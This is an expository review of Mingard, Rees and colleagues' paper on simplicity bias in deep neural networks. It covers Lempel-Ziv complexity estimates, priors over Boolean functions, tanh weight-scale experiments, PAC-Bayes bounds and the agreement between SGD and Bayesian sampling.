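# "Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor" (Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2025)

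## Why large networks do not overfit, and what was known by 2021

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why very large neural networks predict well on data they have never seen. The four authors, all at the University of Oxford, posted a preprint in April 2023 and published the paper in *Nature Communications* in January 2025. They claim that a network's design makes simple input-output rules far more probable than complex ones, even before training, and that this bias is strong enough to offset the much larger number of complex rules. They argue that the bias helps networks predict well because real data also tend to have simple structure.

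A neural network consists of layers of simple units whose connection strengths are adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training usually means stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a family of methods that change the parameters in many small steps until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The trained network is then judged by its generalization error, the fraction of inputs outside the training set that it labels wrongly. Classical statistics suggests that this error will be large when a model has more parameters than data points. Such a model can usually match the data in a great many ways, most of which reproduce accidents of the sample instead of the rule behind it. Statisticians call this overfitting. Yet modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and they work best that way.

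The statistician Leo Breiman raised the problem in a 1995 commentary, written after he had refereed papers for the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Mingard, Rees and colleagues reproduce his four open questions in their supplement. The first is why heavily parameterized neural networks don't overfit the data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and three co-authors sharpened the question with an experiment. They trained AlexNet, a network built for images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. It still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, with only moderately more computation. Random labels contain no pattern, so a network that fits them has memorized them and can do no better than chance on new photographs. The same network could also have memorized the true labels, but when trained on them it generalized,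 even without the standard safeguards against overfitting, such as penalties on large weights.

Mingard and colleagues separate two questions that they think people often conflate. The first-order question, which Breiman raised, is why high-capacity models, those able to fit almost any labels, generalize at all. The second-order question is how to improve a model that already generalizes reasonably well. Most practical work concerns the second question. Training on smaller batches of examples, for instance, has improved accuracy by up to five percentage points, which can matter enormously in an application. But networks perform respectably without such tuning, so tuning cannot explain why they don't overfit. Mingard and colleagues also cite Gaussian processes, the statistical models that randomly initialized networks become as their layers grow infinitely wide. These generalize nearly as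 well as ordinary networks, although they are not trained with SGD. The distinction is reasonable, but it sets a fairly lenient standard, because an effect of a few percentage points does not count against a first-order explanation.

### Counting functions instead of parameters

The Oxford group reframes Breiman's question about parameters as a question about functions. A function here is the complete list of labels that a network gives to the training and test inputs. Many parameter settings produce the same list, and accuracy depends only on the list. Counting parameters also fails for Gaussian processes, which pose the same puzzle but have no fixed set of parameters. With C classes and a test set of T inputs, C^T functions fit the training set perfectly. Nearly all of them do badly on the test inputs, so the network must be biased toward the few that do well. Machine learning researchers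 call this an inductive bias.

"Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor" studies this preference mainly in Boolean functions, a setting small enough to analyse. A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. For n = 2, the inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a function can be written as its four outputs in that order. XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one bit is 1, is 0110. If a learner sees only the labels of the first three inputs, which are 0, 1 and 1, two of the sixteen possible functions fit, XOR (0110) and OR (0111), and the labels alone don't determine which to choose.

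The main experiments use n = 7, which gives 128 possible inputs. Each function is therefore a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. If a network trains on 64 of the inputs, 2^64 functions fit the training data, about 2 × 10^19. At each of the other 64 inputs, half of these functions output 0 and half output 1. An unbiased learner, which picks uniformly at random among the functions that fit, is therefore wrong on half of the unseen inputs on average. Doing better requires an inductive bias. This setting also lets the experimenter choose the target function and so control how complex the data are.

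The authors describe learning in the terms of Bayesian probability. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function f. The likelihood, P(S|f), is the probability of the training labels S given the function, here 1 if f fits them all and 0 otherwise. The posterior, P(f|S), is the probability of each function once one takes the training data into account. Bayes' rule connects them:

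P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

P(S) is the combined prior probability of all the functions that fit the training data. Because the likelihood is either 1 or 0, the data rule out some functions without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. If XOR had ten times the prior probability of OR, it would still be ten times as probable after the three labels above. In this picture, the prior determines which of the fitting functions are most probable. Whether SGD finds functions in those proportions is a separate, empirical question.

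### Measuring simplicity

Occam's razor is the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations. Testing whether P(f) follows it requires a measure of simplicity. The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string and then stops. A short program can print 128 zeros, but a string of 128 coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter strings that could encode them. The choice of programming language changes the length by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. This constant is negligible for very long strings but may not be at 128 bits.

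No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity. To show that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter one, and no general method can determine which of those will ever stop running. This is the halting problem. The authors therefore estimate complexity by compression, with a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv devised in 1976. It reads through a string and builds a dictionary of the distinct patterns, or words, that it meets. For a string x of length L, with N(x) words in the dictionary, the estimate is:

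- K(x) = log₂ L, if x is all 0s or all 1s
- K(x) = log₂ L × [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2, otherwise

For n = 7, the string has 128 bits, so log₂ L is 7. A constant function has complexity 7, and complexity rises by 7 each time the word count, averaged over the two reading directions, rises by one.

The estimate has known defects. It depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, and it assigns high complexity to the binary digits of π, which a short program can generate. Mingard, Rees and colleagues noted in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint version, that it also stretches out the scale for very complex strings. These defects don't seem to invalidate the estimate for Boolean functions, since it correlates with other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for a function. Mingard, Rees and colleagues knew of no such comparison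 for popular image datasets.

### Why random parameters might favour simple functions

A theorem from 1974 suggests why a simplicity bias might arise at all. Leonid Levin considered a universal computer, one that can run any program, fed with random bits. A particular program of length l then turns up with probability 2^−l, and the probability P_U(x) of the output x is the sum over all programs that print it. Levin's coding theorem brackets this probability:

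2^−K(x) ≤ P_U(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c)

Here K(x) is the true Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant that does not depend on x. The lower limit holds because the shortest program alone contributes 2^−K(x) to the probability. The upper limit is more surprising, because it means that a string produced by many long programs cannot be probable unless a short program also produces it.

A neural network does not meet the theorem's assumptions. It is not a universal computer. Anyone can draw its parameters and work out all 128 outputs in a fixed number of steps, which makes P(f) a computable quantity, and Levin's proof of the upper limit depends on P_U being uncomputable. What the Oxford group uses instead is a weaker result that Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis published in 2018 for computable maps from inputs to outputs:

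P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is now an estimate such as the Lempel-Ziv measure, while a and b depend on the map and the measure but not on f. In a network, the map's inputs are the parameters and its outputs are the functions. The bound requires a map that is simple to describe, is nonlinear, sends many inputs to each output, has many possible outputs, and does not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs. Networks plainly satisfy most of these conditions. The last condition is the least understood, and the support for it is empirical, in that nobody has found a complex function with a high probability.

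Even where it holds, the bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability. A map that gave every function the same tiny probability would satisfy it, so the bound cannot establish that networks have a bias; it only limits the form a bias can take. A simple function may also have a probability far below the bound. In 10^8 random draws with n = 5, Mingard and colleagues never obtained the very regular string that consists of 1001 repeated eight times. One has to measure how strong the bias is, and in particular whether it can offset the growing number of functions at higher complexities.

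### The measurements of 2018

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, made the first such measurements on the n = 7 system. Their network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. They drew its parameters at random, up to 10^10 times, and counted how often each function appeared. A few functions appeared repeatedly, and every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Changing the parameter distribution made very little difference.

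When they ranked the functions by frequency, the probabilities followed a version of Zipf's law with no adjustable constants, with the function of rank r having probability 1/(r ln 2^128). The most common function therefore has a probability of about 1%, while the average is about 3 × 10^−39. They inferred that P(f) varies over some 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, since 10^10 draws cannot measure probabilities much below 10^−10, but the bias is already very large within the measured range. They also tested a larger system, a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and found that more probable labelings were again simpler, this time by a measure based on how many inputs lie close to a boundary between classes.

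They then tied the prior to generalization through a PAC-Bayes bound, a theorem that turns P(S) into a limit on the expected error ε. For m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

The limit is lower when a random network is more likely to fit the training labels by luck. For a convolutional network and 10,000 training images in two classes, the measured error was 2.3% and the limit 13.4% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 7.1% and 17.5% on Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and 32.0% and 48.5% on CIFAR-10. The limits are loose, but they rank the datasets correctly. Both the limit and the true error also rise when more of the labels are random. This connects the prior to the experiment of 2016, because labels that a network can only memorize have a far smaller P(S) than labels with a pattern.

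This use of the theorem assumes that SGD finds functions that fit the data in roughly the same proportions as random sampling would. Valle Pérez and colleagues had only limited support for that. On the Boolean system, two SGD variants found individual functions about as often as a Gaussian process predicted, with some scatter, but the match became significantly worse when they gave the Gaussian process a narrower spread of weights. They also found that the spread of weights in networks after SGD training was about ten times smaller than the values in their calculations. Using this smaller spread in the theorem gave upper limits on the error of more than 50%, which are useless. They took this as a possible sign that SGD tends to find better solutions than random sampling does, and wrote that the question needed much more work.

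### Testing whether SGD resembles random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues did that work in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020, published in a journal in 2021). They trained between 10^4 and 10^6 networks per experiment, each from a new random start, and recorded which function each network computed when it first fitted the whole training set. In the central experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even digits on 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each function by its answers on 100 test images, so 2^100 functions, about 10^30, fitted the training data. It was infeasible to draw random parameters until a network fitted all 10,000 images, so they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process and drew 10^6 samples from it.

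The two methods agreed closely. The average error was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for SGD. The samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Gaussian process. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under each method. The two probabilities for a given function typically differed by less than a factor of ten, on a scale where the average function has probability 10^−30. The authors found similar but sometimes looser correlations with other SGD variants, with convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, with a recurrent network on film reviews, and with a small set of radar measurements. They concluded that the prior, rather than a special property of SGD, is the main source of good generalization.

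The 913 shared functions are somewhat weaker evidence than the count suggests. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates of single images gives a good estimate of how often those errors occur together. If SGD and the Gaussian process agree on which of the 100 images are hard, their agreement on hundreds of functions largely follows. The tasks were also easy two-class problems with small test sets, and functions with many errors were too rare under SGD to measure. The agreement was not exact either. Batch size and the choice of optimizer shifted the probabilities slightly, which the paper classed as second-order effects. Later studies have re-examined how far the resemblance extends.

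By 2021, there was good evidence that randomly drawn networks favour simple functions, and fair evidence that SGD preserves this preference. Neither finding showed that the preference causes good generalization. The prior hardly changed with the way the parameters were drawn, which had looked like a strength in 2018 but made causation hard to test, because experimenters could not vary the preference and see whether generalization changed. Mingard and colleagues identify this as the weakness of the earlier work, including their own, because some other property of the networks might have produced the good performance. Ruling that out would require comparing networks with the same size, training method and data, but with priors that favoured simple functions to different degrees.

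## How the 2023 experiments measured the bias toward simple functions

To vary the simplicity bias on its own, Mingard and colleagues used networks whose units apply tanh, a smooth function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. In deep tanh networks, the strength of the bias depends on the weight scale, σ_w. Each initial weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in the layer, so a larger σ_w spreads the weights more widely.

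The main network takes seven bits as input, passes them through ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units, and outputs one number, which counts as 1 if positive and 0 otherwise. It is large enough to compute every Boolean function of seven bits. For values of σ_w from 1 to 8, the researchers drew the parameters at random 10^8 times and recorded which function the network computed each time.

They also sampled a ReLU network, whose prior barely changes with σ_w. Multiplying all its weights by the same positive number rescales the output without changing its sign, so the labels stay the same. The constant offset that each unit adds to its input complicates this slightly. At σ_w = 1 the tanh prior is very close to the ReLU prior, and both follow the 2018 Zipf curve. The σ_w = 1 network can therefore represent ordinary networks. The σ_w = 8 network is deliberately artificial, and practitioners would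 not normally use it.

### Why large weights weaken the bias

When the weights are small, tanh is nearly a straight line, so two inputs that differ in a single bit produce similar activity in every layer. When the weights are large, most units output values close to −1 or 1. A small difference in a unit's input can then push its output from one end to the other, and each layer enlarges the difference. Theoretical work by Ben Poole, Samuel Schoenholz and others in 2016 and 2017 distinguishes an ordered regime, in which all inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, from a chaotic regime, in which even similar inputs become uncorrelated. Without offsets, the border for tanh networks lies at σ_w = 1. With the offsets used in the sampling experiments, the σ_w = 1 network falls slightly on the ordered side, and all the larger values tested give chaotic networks.

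Greg Yang and Hadi Salman showed in 2019 that simplicity bias fades in the chaotic regime. The supplement to the 2025 paper explains why, by working out what happens at the extreme. In an infinitely wide network with random parameters, the outputs before thresholding follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean 0, so their covariances determine the whole prior. Write z(x) for the output on input x. As the number of layers grows without limit, the covariance for two inputs x_a and x_b approaches

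- q, if x_a and x_b are the same input
- qc, if they are different

Here q is the variance of the output and c is the correlation between the outputs for any two different inputs. In the chaotic regime, c falls to 0 as σ_w goes to infinity. Gaussian variables with zero correlation are independent, so each of the m outputs is positive with probability 1/2 regardless of the others. Every list of m labels then has the same probability:

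P(f) = 2^−m

For n = 7, every function has probability 2^−128, so the network has no bias toward any of them. If c stays above zero, the outputs share a common component, and functions with very unequal numbers of 0s and 1s remain more likely. The result requires infinite width, depth and weight scale, and a network with ten layers of 40 units at σ_w = 8 is still some way from that limit. Mingard and colleagues leave open how fast the bias disappears as networks approach the limit.

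Changing the weight scale σ_w can weaken the bias but not strengthen it much. Below σ_w = 1, the tanh units become almost linear and the bias gets slightly weaker again. The authors could not build networks with a much stronger bias, so they tested only the effect of too weak a bias.

### Why the strength of the bias matters

A preference for simple functions has to compete with the number of complex ones. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, because there are 2^K possible descriptions of K bits. Suppose that the prior probability of a single function falls with complexity as 2^(−αK), where α measures the strength of the bias. The prior over complexity, P(K), adds up the probabilities of all functions at complexity K:

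P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

At α = 1 the two exponentials cancel, and every level of complexity has the same total probability. For any smaller α, complex functions have more total probability than simple ones. The table compares functions at K = 20 with functions at K = 120.

| α | Probability of one function at K = 20, relative to one at K = 120 | Total probability at K = 120, relative to K = 20 |
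|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^100, about 10^30 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2^80, about 10^24 | 2^20, about a million |
| 0 | 1 | 2^100, about 10^30 |

In the middle row, where α = 0.8, any given function at K = 20 is about 10^24 times as probable as any given function at K = 120. But a random draw is still a million times more likely to have K = 120 than K = 20, because there are so many more functions at K = 120.

More training data can make up for a weaker bias. Each additional label rules out about half of the complex functions that still fit, so roughly 20 labels cancel a factor of 2^20. But the factor depends on the range of K, which grows with the number of possible inputs. A learner with α = 0.8 needs extra labels equal to about a fifth of that range, however large it is, while one with α = 1 needs none. Mingard and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a learner with α below 1 will probably suffer from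 severe variance, meaning that it finds too many different functions that fit the data. An α above 1 would cause the opposite problem, making complex functions hard to find even when they were needed to fit the data.

The measured priors resemble the first two rows of the table. At σ_w = 1, P(K) is nearly flat. At σ_w = 8, it rises steeply and almost all the probability lies at the complex end. Adding layers to a chaotic network makes the rise steeper.

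The σ_w = 8 network still strongly favors simple functions. The authors estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, which gives each a probability of around 3 × 10^−14. The two constant functions together would appear about once in 10^13 draws. At σ_w = 1, the most common function on the Zipf curve is roughly 10^36 times as probable as the average. Both networks therefore give individual simple functions a higher probability, but only at σ_w = 1 is this preference strong enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions.

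The figure of 10^25 is an extrapolation. In 10^8 draws at σ_w = 8, no function appeared more than once, so the sample doesn't directly measure how much likelier the simple functions are. Mingard et al. extended the measured P(K) down to low complexities along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, then divided it by the estimated number of functions at each complexity level. A smaller system, with n = 5, provides some direct support. It has only about 4.3 billion functions, and 10^8 draws were enough for the σ_w = 8 network to produce the constant functions. In this system, P(K) rose exponentially from the simplest functions to the most complex.

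### A learner with a hard limit on complexity

In a separate experiment, Mingard and colleagues examined what the bias accomplishes by comparing it with a cruder way of avoiding complex functions. They set a cap, K_M, and discarded every function whose complexity exceeded it. They applied the cap to an unbiased learner and to trained networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8, using 100 of the 128 inputs for training. The other 28 inputs can be labelled in 2^28 ways, so about 270 million functions fit the training data, few enough to check one by one. They trained several thousand networks from different random starts and discarded those that had learned a function above the cap.

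Statistical learning theory predicts how the unbiased learner should behave. Let H be the set of allowed functions and m the number of training examples. A function with a true error above ε fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The probability that any such function in H fits is therefore at most |H| e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of functions in the set. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H that fits the training data has an error of at most

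ε = [ln |H| + ln(1/δ)] / m

If function complexity is capped at K_M, |H| is about 2^K_M, so the error bound rises linearly with K_M. For m = 100 and δ = 0.01, a cap of 40 limits the error to about 32%. A cap of 100 raises the bound to about 74%, which is above the 50% error expected from random guessing.

The results follow this prediction. When the cap was below the target function's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training labels. They did best when the cap equalled the target's complexity. Above that point, the unbiased learner's error grew linearly with the cap, toward the 50% it must reach when all functions are available, while the σ_w = 1 network's error changed little. The σ_w = 8 network never learned a function with K below about 70, so a low cap excluded every function it learned. The functions learned by the σ_w = 1 network all had K of at most about 70.

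Removing complex functions matters little at σ_w = 1 because the training data have already eliminated nearly everything that the cap would remove. A flat P(K) gives complex functions as much total prior probability as simple ones, but spreads it over many more functions. For example, with α = 1, a target with K = 40 holds about 2^−40 of the probability at its own level. The functions at K = 120 have the same total probability as those at K = 40, but a typical one matches 100 given labels only by chance, so only about 2^−100 of their probability survives training. The target alone then has about 2^60 times as much probability as all the surviving functions at K = 120.

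The PAC bound depends on the number of allowed functions, not on whether they are simple. A small set of very complicated functions would have the same guarantee if one of them fitted the data. Mingard and colleagues make this point about "Occam's Razor", a well-known paper by Anselm Blumer and others whose result, despite the title, is about the size of the set. Limiting complexity is useful because it makes the set small efficiently, with each bit removed from the limit halving the number of functions. It helps only if the target is simple enough to remain in the set.

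### How exact is the cancellation?

In the published paper's abstract, Mingard and colleagues write that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions. The evidence better fits their preprint's abstract, which describes the bias as "strong enough to counteract" that growth.

The experiments directly measured P(K) and found it nearly flat at σ_w = 1. P(K) equals the number of functions at complexity K times their average probability. If P(K) is flat, the average probability must fall as fast as the number of functions rises, whatever that number is. Because the measured curve is only nearly flat, the two cancel only approximately. Flatness does not establish that the number of functions grows as 2^K, or that the probabilities of individual functions follow 2^−K.

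The number of functions at low K is also extrapolated. Almost all random strings are complex, so a sample of 10^8 contains none of the simple ones. Mingard and colleagues drew a straight line on a logarithmic scale from the edge of the sampled range to K = 7, where the count is exactly two because only the constant functions have that complexity. *Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) has since estimated such counts without assuming a straight line. Ard Louis is an author of both papers. The newer method keeps a set of strings, each below its own complexity limit, flips bits at random, and rejects any flip that would take a string over its limit. The fraction of strings below one limit that also fall below the next gives the ratio between the sizes of the two groups. Multiplying these ratios gives the number of strings at every level, down to the simplest.

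For 30-bit strings, the estimates matched a complete count of all 10^9 or so. For strings of 64 to 640 bits, the logarithm of the number of strings at each complexity K rose almost linearly with K over much of the range, then curved into a rounded peak where K roughly equals the string length. This supports the extrapolation at low complexity, but it also means that 2^K describes the count poorly near the peak, where the σ_w = 8 prior concentrates.

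The Lempel-Ziv scale makes an exact match impossible there. Its values reach 179 for 128-bit strings, although writing out such a string takes only about 128 bits and there are only 2^128 of them. Mingard et al. consider this stretching unimportant for their qualitative results because they rarely need to compare functions at the top of the scale.

Individual functions can depart much further from the rule than the averages do, since the bound on P(f) is only an upper limit. The function 1001 repeated eight times outputs 1 exactly when the last two input bits are equal. It never turned up in the n = 5 draws, even though this description is short. The function 0011 repeated eight times copies one of the input bits, and the σ_w = 1 network learned it well from 16 labelled inputs. The network generalized much less well on the 1001 function and did worse than chance on parity, which depends on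 whether the number of 1s in the input is even or odd. With n = 7 and 100 training inputs, it learned both parity and the longer version of the 1001 function. The authors suggest that the larger training set may be part of the reason.

Simple functions with low probability do not contradict the overall pattern if an earlier theoretical result carries over to networks. Under that result, a simple output whose probability is far below the upper limit must come from inputs that are simpler than average. For a network, the inputs are parameter settings. Most of these are complex, so few can produce such functions, and the functions' total probability is small. The proof covers discrete inputs, but Mingard and colleagues argue that it extends to continuous weights if they are rounded to a grid. A network may still have little preference for a particular target that looks simple, and P(K) alone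 cannot be used to identify such targets.

### Would another measure of simplicity give the same result?

The supplement repeats the comparison of priors with two other complexity measures. One is the entropy of the output string, which depends only on the proportion of 1s and is highest when 0s and 1s are equally common. This measure is crude because it gives the regular string 010101... the highest possible value. The other is the size of the smallest logical formula for the function in one of two standard forms, an OR of ANDs or an AND of ORs. The curves differ in detail between measures, so P(K) need not be equally flat on each. On all three measures, though, the σ_w = 8 prior is much closer than the σ_w = 1 prior to the result for random strings, so the contrast between the two networks does not depend on Lempel-Ziv compression.

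The Oxford group had also proved a theorem about entropy: a perceptron, a network without hidden layers, produces every possible number of 1s with equal probability if it has random weights and no offset. Far more functions have about 64 ones than have very few, so each of the rare, unbalanced functions is far more probable on average, which exactly offsets their rarity. The theorem covers a much simpler network and uses a cruder measure, but it suggests that part of the simplicity bias in deeper networks is a tendency to give most inputs the same label. This tendency doesn't explain all of the bias, since the group also found that, among functions with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the regular 010101... was much more common than average.

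Erturk and colleagues compared Lempel-Ziv complexity with other measures on 200-bit strings from the whole range of complexity. It agreed closely with context tree weighting, which works quite differently, by predicting each bit from the bits before it. It agreed less well with a measure based on the output of very small Turing machines, which gave high values to many strings with low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Measures based on repeated patterns therefore tend to agree with one another, but strings with other kinds of short description can score differently on each measure.

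The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg objects to a broader reading of the results. In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), he argues that a prior resembling one compression algorithm is not a meaningful stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. Any computable prediction method assigns probabilities, and one can convert these into description lengths, with shorter descriptions for more probable outcomes. Every such method therefore favours simplicity according to some code, so calling a network "biased toward simplicity" is informative only if one specifies the code. Sterkenburg accepts that the match between this particular bias and real data is interesting and possibly significant, but he treats it as a starting point for asking which kinds of data suit networks. His objection weakens the link to Kolmogorov complexity more than it weakens the experiment, because the contrast between σ_w =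 1 and σ_w = 8 requires only a measure that separates the functions networks favour from the far larger number they could compute.

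## Predicting what trained networks learn on structured and random data

P(K) describes networks with random parameters. Mingard and colleagues trained networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 on Boolean functions of known complexity to find out how this difference affects learning. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs, chosen at random, and stopped as soon as it classified all 64 correctly. They then counted its errors on the other 64. They repeated this 1,000 times for each target function, with new initial weights and a new training set each time.

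On simple targets, the σ_w = 1 networks made significantly fewer errors than the σ_w = 8 networks. The unbiased learner did no better than chance on any target. The researchers examined three targets more closely, with complexities of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5 on the Lempel-Ziv scale, which runs from 7 to about 179 here. The function that the σ_w = 1 networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target. The gap in error narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both kinds of network did poorly on very complex targets. Using the same 64 training inputs for all 1,000 runs gave similar results, so the difference between the networks does not depend on varying the training set.

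The choice of targets probably favors the σ_w = 1 networks somewhat. Mingard, Rees and colleagues explain in the *Supplementary Information* that they made targets by shuffling strings with a set number of 1s and sorting the results by complexity. A shuffled string with equal numbers of 0s and 1s is almost never simple, so in most of the simple targets one label was far more common than the other. Networks that tend to give most inputs the same label have an advantage on such targets. That tendency can't fully explain the σ_w = 1 results, because the network also learned the evenly balanced 1001 pattern when it had more training data.

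### Why the advantage has to run out

Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert showed in the 1990s, in results known as no-free-lunch theorems, that all learners have the same average error over all possible targets. The Boolean functions that fit a given set of training data split evenly between 0 and 1 at every unseen input, so any prediction there is right for exactly half of the possible targets. The average error on unseen inputs is therefore 50% for a σ_w = 1 network, a σ_w = 8 network and the unbiased learner.

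A network that beats chance on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on others. The loss can be too small to notice because it is spread over so many complex functions. With an ideal measure of complexity, only about one in 2^27 functions has K of at most 100. A learner that made no errors on any of these would have an average error of just 50.0000004% on the rest. The loss is visible in a few cases, such as parity at n = 5.

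Mingard and colleagues' PAC-Bayes bounds on the error fit this pattern. For the most complex targets, the bound is lower at σ_w = 8 than at σ_w = 1, because the σ_w = 8 prior gives complex functions more probability. These are only upper bounds, calculated from extrapolated priors, so they don't establish that the σ_w = 8 network has lower error on those targets.

The theorem also means that a bias toward simplicity cannot explain good generalization without some assumption about the data. Mingard and colleagues accept this but point out that knowing nothing about one's data would be very odd. Even the weak assumption that a target is somewhat below the maximum complexity excludes most functions.

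### From the prior to a prediction

The next step was to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks would learn. Whether a function's likelihood is 1 or 0 depends partly on which inputs happen to be in the training set, so the researchers averaged it over all training sets of size m. Let ε(f) be the fraction of all 128 inputs that the function f labels differently from the target. One randomly chosen input fails to expose an error with probability 1 − ε(f), and m independent choices all fail to do so with probability

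(1 − ε(f))^m

Putting this average likelihood into Bayes' rule gives the average posterior:

average P(f|S) ≈ P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m / average P(S)

This replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, which is accurate if P(S) varies little from one training set to another. The researchers expected little variation unless the training set was very small.

Nobody can evaluate this formula for 2^128 functions, so they grouped the functions by complexity and used what they call a decoupling approximation:

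average P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × L₅(K)

Here L₅(K) is the average of (1 − ε)^m over the five functions of complexity K that make the fewest errors. Mingard et al. looked for these functions by checking every function within five errors of the target, about 276 million, and sampling functions further away. The network affects only P(K), and the data affect only L₅(K). A final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1.

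Using only the best functions makes sense because the likelihood falls exponentially with the number of errors. But multiplying by all of P(K) treats every function at complexity K as if it fitted as well as the best five, when nearly all fit far worse. The shape of the prediction will be right only if functions close to the target hold a similar share of the probability at each complexity level. Mingard and colleagues do not derive this. They justify the approximation by its success and write that they would like to be able to justify it in advance. The predictions changed little when they used the single best function or the best 50 instead of five.

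### A worked case

The average likelihood is itself approximate, because (1 − ε)^m is exact only if inputs can repeat in the training set, and in the experiment they cannot. A function with ten errors fits a training set of 64 only if all ten misclassified inputs are among the 64 left out. The supplement gives an exact count for this case, and the table compares the approximate and exact values at m = 64.

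| Errors among the 128 inputs | (1 − ε)^64 | Exact probability of fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0007 |

For ten errors, the formula is too high by a factor of about eight. Mingard and colleagues describe the two expressions as close when ε is small and m is large. But with only 128 inputs, a larger training set makes them agree less, and at m = 100 the formula is too high by a factor of about 5,000 for ten errors. The formula therefore gives too much weight to functions that differ from the target on several inputs.

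In an example with invented but plausible numbers, the target has K = 31.5 and the best function at K = 131.5 makes ten errors. The comparison includes only the best function at each level. If P(K) is flat, roughly as at σ_w = 1, the prediction makes K = 131.5 0.0055 times as probable as the target's level. If P(K) rises by a factor of 2^20 over those 100 units, as it would with α = 0.8, the complex level becomes about 5,700 times as probable as the target's. Replacing the faulty likelihood with the exact count reduces this to about 700, but the weakly biased network still ends up with functions that are too complex.

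### How well the prediction fits

Mingard and colleagues compared the predictions with the complexities of the functions that 1,000 trained networks learned, for three targets and several training set sizes. The predictions followed the main trends. With more training data, L₅(K) peaked more sharply around the target's complexity, and the complexities of the learned functions became more concentrated there.

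The σ_w = 8 networks are the harder test of the prediction. At σ_w = 1, P(K) is nearly flat, so the prediction is little more than the likelihood curve, which the researchers calculated from the complete list of the target's labels. At σ_w = 8, P(K) rises steeply, so the likelihood curve alone would give the wrong answer. The prediction multiplies the curve by this prior, and it still tracked what the networks learned.

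According to the *Peer Review File*, a referee asked for a statistical test showing no significant difference between the predicted and measured histograms. The authors added a comparison using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The average divergence between the predictions and the trained networks was 0.27 for one value of σ_w and 0.28 for the other, compared with 2.26 between the trained σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 networks. The 2.26 figure probably understates the contrast, because the divergence becomes very large where histograms don't overlap and the published scale stops at 3.

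They also ran t-tests, which check whether two distributions have the same mean. The t-value was above 3 in all but two cases, both at σ_w = 8, so the predicted mean was almost always detectably wrong, the opposite of what the referee had hoped for. With samples this large, even a small discrepancy is detectable. If both histograms held 1,000 values with a similar spread, a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation would give a t-value of 3. The prediction is a good approximation and easily separates the two kinds of network, but it is not exact, so calling it "accurate", as the abstract does, is a little generous.

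### A check with very wide networks

The group's 2021 comparison found that SGD learns functions in roughly the proportions that Bayesian sampling predicts. To check this on the Boolean system, the researchers compared their small trained networks, which had ten layers of 64 units, with an infinite-width Gaussian process, which they approximated with a network 16,384 units wide. In this wide network, they froze every layer except the last and trained that layer until its error was almost zero. Both kinds of network used squared-error loss, which measures how far each output is from +1 or −1.

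The Gaussian process, the trained networks and the decoupling approximation gave similar histograms for the same three targets and for training sets of 32, 64 and 100 inputs. Mingard and colleagues conclude that network size is not an important factor in the first-order question. The agreement also makes it less likely that the fit depends on how SGD moves through the parameters of all the layers. However, Mingard and colleagues judged the agreement from the plots, and the histograms group functions by complexity, so two methods could produce similar histograms while favouring different individual functions.

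### The same prior with different results

ReLU networks are a useful control for the main experiment because raising σ_w hardly changes their prior. If large weights harmed learning for some reason unrelated to the prior, ReLU networks should generalize worse too. But with cross-entropy loss, which the main experiment used, they still generalized well at large σ_w, while tanh networks got worse. This is some of the best evidence that the prior causes the difference.

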